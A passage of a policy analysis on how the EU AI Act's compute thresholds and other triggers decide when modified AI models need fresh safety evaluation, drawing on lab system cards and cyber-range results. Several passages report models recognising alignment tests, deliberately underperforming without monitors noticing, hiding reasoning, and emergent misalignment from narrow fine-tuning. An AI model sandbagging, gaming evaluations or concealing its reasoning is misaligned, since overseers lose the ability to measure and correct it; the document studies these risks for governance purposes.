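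OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, but with less information about the compute used. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's data that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

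This comparison shows that pre-training can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but it doesn't show that the reinforcement learning used little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns in *How far can reasoning models scale* that a good benchmark score reveals little about how much compute went into a model's reasoning training. It is more definite about o1, the first of these reasoning models. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o in mathematics and science to a new training method, not to a lot more training compute.

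Reinforcement learning has since come to use much more compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commentator's analysis, estimates that it had almost caught up with pre-training by the time of xAI's Grok 4. A modification on that scale would pass the one-third threshold, as Cursor's apparently did. The criterion can therefore catch the largest reinforcement learning runs, but it misses the early gains, which take little compute because the base model has had little or no such training.

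#### Changes in behaviour

A small amount of training can also change how a model behaves on tasks that the training didn't cover. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from April 2026 on whether models can follow instructions about how to write out their reasoning. This matters for safety because some developers monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and a model with more control over it might be better at hiding them. METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small datasets of examples that followed such instructions. On tasks outside those datasets, the average success rate rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The models still failed over 90% of the time, so the result is better evidence that the effects of small changes spread to other tasks than that such changes are dangerous.

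A more worrying version is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a few thousand examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use a millionth of the compute that the one-third criterion requires. Modest fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

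Most small modifications probably do none of this. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, compared three families of fine-tuned models with their base models. In every case, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the compute used to train the base model. Fine-tuning could raise scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks, but they accept the common view that it usually adjusts a model's general abilities without increasing them much. This supports the Commission's decision to exempt most fine-tuning from the provider duties. It is less reassuring about systemic risk, which can depend on a narrow skill such as finding flaws in software.

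### Gains with no training at all

DeepSeek improved R1-Zero's accuracy further without changing its weights. It had the model answer each competition problem several times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, which removed about two fifths of the remaining errors. This method uses no training compute, so the modifier's ratio would be zero and would fall below any positive threshold.

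Improving a model by a given amount can take a much smaller increase in inference compute, the compute used to produce answers, than in training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the two using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of long answers, so a company might do a short training run, which would count toward the criterion, and get much of the benefit later from long answers, which would not.

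*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's compute threshold and its American and British counterparts, and finds that none attaches duties to inference. The American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is no longer in force. In Ansari's example, a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one attempt might need only 10^24 if it could reason for longer or try many times. Tools and scaffolding can similarly turn a modest model into a capable agent.

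Some indirect evidence suggests that tools and repeated attempts matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. The fourth, which showed no such acceleration, barred external tools and limited the number of attempts. Part of the recent progress may therefore depend on how people run the models, but the four measures also differ in other ways.

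Inference has limits of its own. Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help. A user also pays for the extra compute with every answer, whereas the developer pays for training once. This makes inference less attractive for a product with millions of users than for someone who needs a few very good answers, as an attacker looking for a single software flaw might.

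A regulator can't simply add inference to the compute total. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that the benefit of extra inference depends heavily on the task, the model and the technique, and that researchers understand it much less well than the benefit of more training. Several companies may also run the same agent without knowing about each other, so nobody could add up the total. Some agents keep learning while they work, which makes it harder to separate inference from training.

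### Large changes that may be harmless

False alarms are harder to document because few companies have made modifications large enough to meet the criterion. A hypothetical example shows how one could happen.

Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. A Polish company wants a version that writes excellent Polish. It collects 700 billion tokens of Polish novels, newspapers and official documents, and trains all the weights on them ten times over. The modification uses

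6 × (100 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 35% of the original compute. The company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and evaluate the model.

Suppose the evaluations find that the Polish version writes much better Polish but is no better than the original at hacking or biology, and refuses just as many dangerous requests. Compute would then have overstated the change, for two reasons. The criterion counts every token equally, whether it comes from a novel or a manual on computer intrusion. It also counts the tenth pass through the data in full, although the model probably learned much less from that pass than from the first.

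These results might not release the company from its duties. To rebut the presumption of systemic risk, it would have to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but a version as capable as a leading model clearly is among them. It would do better to argue that it never became a provider because the model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk had not changed significantly. But to make that argument convincingly, it would first have to do much of the testing it hoped to avoid.

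Before the tests, the company couldn't have been sure that the change was harmless. A model that writes better Polish might also be better at manipulating Polish speakers. Long training on ordinary text, with no examples of refusals, might have weakened the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The evaluation would have been useful even if it found no problems, but that doesn't settle whether its cost was reasonable.

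For ordinary models, false alarms are much less burdensome. If training the original model had taken 10^24 FLOP and the Polish company had used 35% of that, the company would have had only the documentation and copyright duties. The copyright duties are meant for material like a large body of Polish novels, so in that respect the compute test would have identified the right company.

### When the same compute buys more

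As training methods improve, a given amount of compute produces more ability, so a fixed limit in FLOP does not represent the same level of ability from one year to the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 3.3 × 10^24 next year and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. In two years, a developer could match today's systemic-risk models with a ninth of the compute and stay far below the threshold. Its model might not be among the most advanced by then, so the law might not treat it as having systemic risk. But the model could still help an attacker as much as today's models can.

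The one-third criterion is relative to the original model's compute, but better methods affect it too. If a company modifies a two-year-old model with methods that are nine times as efficient, a change that would once have taken a third of the original compute takes 3.7%. This error is larger for older base models, so it shrinks again when modifiers move to a newer one. The fallback thresholds are fixed amounts, so they do not adjust in this way.

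Recent data from OpenAI suggest that models are improving faster, but they don't show how much of this comes from efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tested on part of its own code. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

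Loss can fall because developers use more compute or because they use it more efficiently. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, its new models exceed the compute threshold by a wider margin and the rule works as intended. But if it mainly became more efficient, other developers may soon reach the same ability with less compute, and more models with that ability will fall below the threshold.

Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a simpler explanation should come first: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips that had since become available. If so, more compute and better methods both contributed, and the sudden drop is of little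 use for predicting the future rate of either. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of data.

The data also leave out post-training. Reinforcement learning produced much of the improvement in the cases above, but pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company that modifies a finished model could therefore benefit from better reinforcement-learning methods, and this curve would not show the improvement.

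Efficiency gains at the leading companies may not help smaller ones as much. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes many new methods as having little effect in small training runs but more effect as runs get larger. If so, better methods would erode the 10^25 FLOP threshold faster than the 10^23 one, and would help a modifier with a huge budget more than a small firm.

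Heim and Koessler expected better methods to weaken compute thresholds gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust them. They also saw reasons to raise a threshold over time, for example if models above it turned out to pose little risk. Article 51(3) of the Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure, or add other indicators, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission must do this through a delegated act, which is slower than amending the guidelines that contain the one-third criterion.

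### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to make a model more capable while staying below a legal limit on training compute. They estimated how much compute each could save and proposed that regulators account for these savings.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Performance rises by a statistically significant 2% or so once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the initial compute | Count fine-tuning towards the American threshold once it exceeds 15% |
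| Reusing a trained model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about nine tenths of the compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
| Model expansion, which enlarges a trained model and continues its training | Saves 20% to 76% of the compute | Allow for that saving |
| More inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 99% of the training compute | Take inference into account |

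For mathematics and programming, they estimate that inference can replace even more training, though only with 100,000 to a million times more of it.

The Commission already counts fine-tuning towards the 10^25 threshold, so the first repair would add little there and is more useful as a comparison with the one-third criterion. If performance changes measurably at about 14%, the one-third criterion is more than twice as high as it needs to be. But DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, at 5.3%, would fall below even a 15% limit. The 2% estimate concerns general performance, and a single skill can improve much more than general performance does.

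Distillation is a more serious gap because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model. Pistillo and Villalobos's repair would multiply the compute used in distillation by up to ten. With the full multiplier, a company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on a stronger model's outputs would be treated as having used 3 × 10^25, and the Act's presumption would apply. They did not write the repair for the one-third criterion, but the same reasoning applies. A modifier that used distillation and 4% of the original compute would count as having used 40%, which is more than one-third.

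Because tenfold is the upper limit of the saving from distillation, a regulator that always assumed it would catch many distilled models that are no more capable than others of their size. The range for model expansion causes the same problem. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a 20% saving makes that equivalent to 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, while a 76% saving makes it equivalent to 1.7 × 10^25, which is well above it. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. A company could reasonably object to replacing a simple rule with a multiplier that nobody can calculate precisely.

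Other proposals keep compute but divide it up differently:

- **A lower limit for reasoning models.** In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord tentatively suggests covering all models with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also those above a smaller figure, such as 10^24, if post-training has prepared them to benefit from a lot of inference.
- **A separate limit for post-training.** *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. One of them would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, a tenth as much.
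- **A fixed limit for fine-tuning large models.** A Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of $10 million. Versions below the compute limit would have remained in the law as "derivatives" of the original, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

The second proposal comes closest to fixing the problem with reinforcement learning that uses little compute, but a fixed limit would bring back the unequal treatment of large and small models that the Commission wanted to avoid. None of the three proposals would catch a new tool or better instructions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might exploit this kind of gap under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The company could adapt a model through prompts instead of fine-tuning, then argue that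 it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

### What each error costs

Moving a single threshold can't reduce both misses and false alarms. The Commission chose a high one, so false alarms should be rare, but the criterion misses nearly every important change that takes little compute. Lowering the threshold to 5% would have covered DeepSeek's full training programme, though not the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero by itself, which produced the jump in the mathematics score. It would also have covered many more companies whose changes were harmless.

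Doctors can accept false alarms from a screening test if the follow-up test is quick and reliable. Here, a company that exceeds the threshold for a model with systemic risk takes on a frontier developer's full set of duties, some of which last as long as the model is on the market. That is a good reason for a high threshold, though it would be weaker if there were a less burdensome second step for doubtful cases.

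Under the Act, the Commission can designate a whole model as having systemic risk even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should do so for ESM3, a leading protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The proposal is open to challenge because, under the Commission's indicative test, a general-purpose model can generate language, images or video. The guidelines set out no comparable designation process for modifications. The Commission could still argue that a modification that used little compute had changed a model significantly, but it would first have to learn of the modification, and companies have no duty to report modifications below the threshold.

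When the compute threshold misses an important change, the consequences depend on who made the change. Suppose reinforcement learning with 5% of the original compute makes a model with systemic risk much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. If an outside company did this with downloaded weights, it has no duty to evaluate the model, because it used less than a third of the original compute. The original provider has no duty to test the result either, and may never hear of it. The new version could go on sale before anyone has measured its hacking ability.

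If the original provider did the same training and has signed the Code, the 5% doesn't matter. Its lighter tests should show the higher hacking scores, and if the gain is material, it must do a full assessment before release.

The Code's tests can also fail, because the company decides when to run the lighter ones and which abilities they cover. The tests may also be better at detecting new skills than changes in behaviour. Research that METR summarised in its *Notes* in November 2026 examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave well only during the test, so a company could run all its planned tests after an update and still miss a change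 for the worse.

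## Triggers based on test results, technique or elapsed time

Compute is only one possible signal that a model needs a new evaluation. A rule could instead depend on how much the model's behaviour has changed, what kind of change the developer made, or how long ago the model was last tested. The large developers already combine these signals in their safety policies.

### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

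In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, Pacchiardi and colleagues set out how a regulator could decide from a modified model's behaviour whether it is a new model. The European Commission (2025) says the study was one of six that informed its guidelines, although it chose compute for the rule itself.

Their preferred method compares the "capability profiles" of the original and the modified model. A profile has a score for each of four broad cognitive domains, such as logical reasoning. The scores come from a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, which rates how demanding each test question is and then estimates the level of demand a model can handle. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same profiles to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so one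 round of testing could inform both decisions.

The distance between two profiles is the sum of the changes in the four scores, ignoring their direction:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Suppose a model scores 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 3.0 before a modification and 3.2, 3.4, 4.0 and 4.1 after it. Adding the sizes of the four changes gives a distance of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 1.1 = 1.4. A regulator could instead use only the largest change, here 1.1, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accumulates over successive updates. If three updates each raise a different score by 0.3, the sum reaches 0.9 while the largest change is still 0.3. The sum accumulates only if later updates don't reverse earlier ones.

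The sum also counts decreases in scores the same way as increases. If a developer compresses a model and every score falls by 0.5, the distance is 2.0, which is more than in the first example. Yet the weaker model is probably less dangerous. Such false alarms could be common, since it is much easier to remove a model's skills than to add new ones. A regulator interested only in risk could count only the increases.

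The other method compares answers question by question. It uses a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is about 0.71. Two identical models that are certain of every answer score 1, and unrelated models score 0. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option, which outsiders often can't see, but a simpler version needs only the chosen answers.

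The two methods can give different results. If a modified model solved as many problems as before at every level of difficulty, but different ones, its profile would stay the same while CAPA would fall. If it gave the same answers as before except on the hardest problems, which it now solved, CAPA would hardly change but the profile would rise. The second change matters more for dangerous capabilities.

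Neither method fits systemic risk well. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose profiles to capture broad changes and accept that a model that improves only at a few specific tasks would not count as new. Finding software flaws could be one of those tasks. Question-by-question comparison can focus on a narrow field, but its result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Both methods also leave out new tools, scaffolding and better prompts, which the researchers treat as changes to the system around the model. They suggest adding a profile of propensities in future work.

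The study doesn't set a threshold either. Choosing one is a policy decision, and a regulator would want to know how many modified models would need a fresh evaluation under each possible threshold. The study did not have that data. It also doesn't report any trial of the method on modified models.

It does describe an experiment that could reduce the testing the method requires. Researchers would modify several models by different amounts, measure how much their profiles change, and check whether something easier to observe predicts that change. For example, they could store the weights of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a regulator could set a limit in bits and skip the tests. The same experiment with fine-tuning would show how well compute predicts a change in behaviour, evidence that the one-third criterion lacks.

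### Sorting changes by technique

Under a rule based on technique, the need for a fresh evaluation would depend on what the developer did to the model. Saving the weights in another file format, moving the model to different chips or using a faster algorithm that produces identical results wouldn't require one, because these changes can't affect the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, unlearning (removing information from a model), pruning (cutting out parts of the network) and quantisation can all affect it.

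Some academics have proposed a test to separate substantial modifications from insubstantial ones. It would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of the risks a change could introduce or increase. Companies would test the base model and the modified one together. They would also use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a product can fail and the effects of each. Small firms could follow simpler procedures but would remain liable for harm.

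A consequence scan could catch a modification that a compute-based trigger would miss, such as a short fine-tuning run on examples of computer intrusion, because the purpose of the data is obvious. It would probably not have caught emergent misalignment, because the modifier would have had to foresee bad behaviour in conversations unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

Technique by itself is a poor predictor of the outcome. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model more polite or better at breaking into networks. Fine-tuning methods also differ greatly in how much computing power they need. Low-rank adaptation, a popular method, needs less than retraining every weight because it trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore warn that it is hard to link measures such as compute to behaviour without considering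 the particular algorithm. A list of regulated techniques would also need updating whenever someone invented a new one.

For high-risk systems, the Act partly avoids these problems by not counting a change as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw it in the first conformity assessment. A similar rule for models would let a provider describe its future fine-tuning, show that the model would stay within certain limits, and then update it freely. But nobody knows how to guarantee such limits for fine-tuning, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a method will appear soon. The Act's other test for systems, a change of intended purpose, does not transfer well to models either because, as CERRE notes, the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to discern.

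### From fixed multiples to judgement

The companies' earlier policies set numerical triggers. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods had accumulated. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models again after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

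Under those rules, a company that spent six months refining a model had to reassess it even if the refinements took hardly any compute. The time-based trigger also needed no measurement, whereas effective compute depends on an estimate of how much training methods have improved.

Later policies leave more to judgement. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how it affects the previous report. Version 3.0 also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on overall risk.

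OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model that make the old reports inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a further assessment of later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. These conditions resemble Measure 7.6 of the Code and have the same weakness, which is that the company decides what is significant, unexpected or material.

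Companies sometimes test a model when their own policy might not require it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the model doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, because Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models are stronger. Anthropic tested the model's risk anyway and found that the alignment risk was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

A trigger based on elapsed time can't be disputed in this way, but it can be too slow. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks a model's "time horizon" in cybersecurity, which is the length of the tasks it can complete by itself, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised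 this to 4.7 months.

At the earlier rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months. At the later rate, it grows by a factor of 2.4, and a regulator would need a report every three and a half months to keep growth between reports to a factor of 1.7. These rates describe successive models from all leading developers, and a single model that its company adjusts slightly will usually change less. But the amount of growth in the Code's six-month period would still change whenever the rate did.

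### Two point releases in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

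One set of capability tests can therefore serve both products, but one set of safeguard tests can't, because their safeguards differ. Even if tests show that Fable refuses nearly all dangerous requests in biology, Mythos users may still get answers to some of them.

Anthropic ran new biology trials with human participants instead of simply carrying over its results from the previous version, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing expert teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model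 often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second, higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it. A company that reruns a test without setting a numerical threshold in advance can decide that almost any moderate gain is not enough.

For alignment, Anthropic instead updated its earlier risk assessment. The system card also reports on testing by METR and AISI. This mix of new trials, updates and outside tests resembles the approach in the Code's rule on reusing results that are still appropriate.

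A risk assessment can change for reasons unrelated to the new version. In the system card for the previous release, Fable and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", explaining that recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Comparing version 5.1 with the one before it would not have prompted that revision.

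OpenAI rated its release of the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, as it had rated GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Critical was the highest level in the 2025 version of the framework. A successor to a model at the top of the scale has no further threshold to cross, however much it improves. The Code avoids this problem by requiring at least one risk tier that the model has not reached, so a signatory in this position would have to add one.

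GPT-6 Astra shows how an assessment can change between releases. According to the changelog in its system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September and added the model's results on the new versions. Without those results, nobody could fairly compare the model with a successor tested only on the updated evaluations. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The appendix describes them as built on existing capabilities. The change in affordances could still be material under the Code, depending largely on whether the earlier tests included an agent that works continuously.

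OpenAI also carried results over in its 2025 GPT-5 system card. It did not rerun the safety evaluations for a "pro" setting that uses extra computing power to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel, because it considered the results for the ordinary setting strong proxies. That may well have been right, but more inference compute is one of the Code's examples of a material change, so a signatory doing the same would need evidence that the extra computing power added little in the relevant areas.

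### A jump that forecasts missed

AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In AISI's tests, it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

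The institute then built harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to see whether models can find an attack path in a network where nobody has planted one.

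| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The head of AISI wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The people who built the range were surprised even though they had followed these models closely for years, and they would hardly have learned more from a version number or a compute figure.

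Other tests of the same two models showed a smaller rise. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real systems. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. How large an improvement appears after an update depends partly on the difficulty of the test.

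A test can also become too easy for its success rate to show improvement. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so a trigger based on success rate would have shown no change between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. But the newer model needed a little over a third of the time and 39% of the money. Attackers can launch more attacks when each one costs less, although GPT-6's cost of $429 would not have deterred a serious attacker either.

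These results measure the models' capability, not what the public can do with them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

### Small tests before large ones

A trigger based on test results is circular, because someone has to test the model to find out whether it needs testing. Companies address this by running less demanding screening tests, such as the Code's lighter-touch evaluations, and using the results to decide when to run the more demanding ones.

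Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI's preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tested its safeguards more heavily and strengthened its security controls before it had a final answer. It then assessed the model against the two definitions of Critical and announced that access to the most advanced cyber capabilities would be more limited than access to the model itself. "Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a screening test, which is meant to find cases worth a closer look.

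How often a company can afford to run a test depends on whether the main expense is building it or repeating it. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, but 12 runs at the median cost come to only about $2,000 in model usage. Once a range like this exists, a company has little reason not to run it on every release. Trials with human experts need new people and more hours of their time each time, so a company will want a reason to repeat them.

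The circularity is a bigger problem for a firm that modifies someone else's model, because it would have to test both versions just to learn whether it counted as a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such measurements to be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find reliable proxies.

#### A screening threshold with noise

Suppose a company has found in a full assessment that its model completes 30% of hacking tasks, and it would consider a rise to 40% material. After each update, the company runs a screening test of 200 tasks, each attempted once, and must choose the score at which to start a full assessment.

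Chance affects the score. Even if the update changed nothing, the result would vary around 30%, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

Suppose 90 out of 100 updates leave the true rate at 30% and the other 10 raise it to 40%. The table shows how many errors to expect.

| Score that triggers a full assessment | False alarms (out of 90) | Missed changes (out of 10) |
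|---|---|---|
| 33% or more | 18 | 0.2 |
| 35% or more | 7 | 0.6 |
| 40% or more | 0.2 | 4.7 |

A threshold of 40%, the level the company worries about, misses almost half of the material changes, because a model with a true rate of 40% will score below 40% nearly half the time. A threshold of 33% catches almost all of them, but about two thirds of the full assessments it triggers turn out to be unnecessary. The company must decide how many unnecessary assessments it will accept to avoid missing one material change, and the AI Office could ask it to record that decision.

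A larger test reduces both false alarms and missed changes. With 800 tasks and a threshold of 35%, the rate of each falls below 0.2%. The tasks have to be different, because repeating the same 200 four times adds less information. Alternatively, a company can run more tasks only when the result is unclear. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues an evaluation while the uncertainty is high and stops it once the estimate is precise enough. In this example, a company could stop early if the model scored 20% after 100 tasks, but would need to run more if it scored 35%.

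Companies run many screening tests at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 7% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model will fail at least one about half the time. To reduce false alarms, a company could repeat any failed test with fresh tasks before it begins a full assessment.

Large simulations have the opposite problem, because each run is long and there are few of them. AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. If the two were equally good, a gain at least that large would still occur by chance about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, because it also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that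 no model had completed before, but the first result alone would not have established that. By contrast, chance can't plausibly explain why GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy when GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Scores that are too low

More tasks reduce noise, but they don't help if the test systematically underestimates the model. Suppose the update in the example raised the hacking rate to 40%, but a clumsy setup lowers the average measured rate to 34%. With 200 tasks and a threshold of 35%, the company has a 41% chance of noticing. With 800 tasks, the chance falls to 29%, because the results stay closer to 34%.

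Weak elicitation is the more common cause. In trials of Mythos 5.2, teams reported operational problems caused partly by the products and tools around the model. A company can reduce the error by giving outside testers a model without safeguards, as OpenAI did for AISI, and by putting as much effort into the new version as into the old one. It can also briefly train the model on similar tasks to see what it can learn with little help.

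The old and new versions of a model need equal testing effort, whichever would otherwise get more. In its blog post on the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stated that scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. In Fortune (2026), the researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get better numbers. Picking the best result flatters a model in marketing, but it is sensible in safety testing because an attacker will also use the best setting. Both versions still need the same treatment. In the 200-task example, the best of five runs of an unchanged model averages almost four points above its true rate, so a company that compares it with a single run of the old version would see a gain that isn't there.

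A model that recognises a test can also hold back deliberately. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this in an experiment, the model could underperform without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI adds that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A developer therefore can't treat reasoning that shows no sign of holding back as proof that a low score reflects the model's full ability, although the experiment doesn't show that the model holds back unprompted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

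The available remedies are partial:

- **More realistic tests.** The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, includes a test of destructive behaviour built from transcripts of its coding tool. A test that starts from real work gives a model fewer clues than an invented scenario.
- **Training on correct solutions.** If a model's score leaps after a small amount of such training, it may have been holding back before.
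- **Looking inside the model.** Developers can search its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. This needs access to the weights, so most outsiders can't do it.
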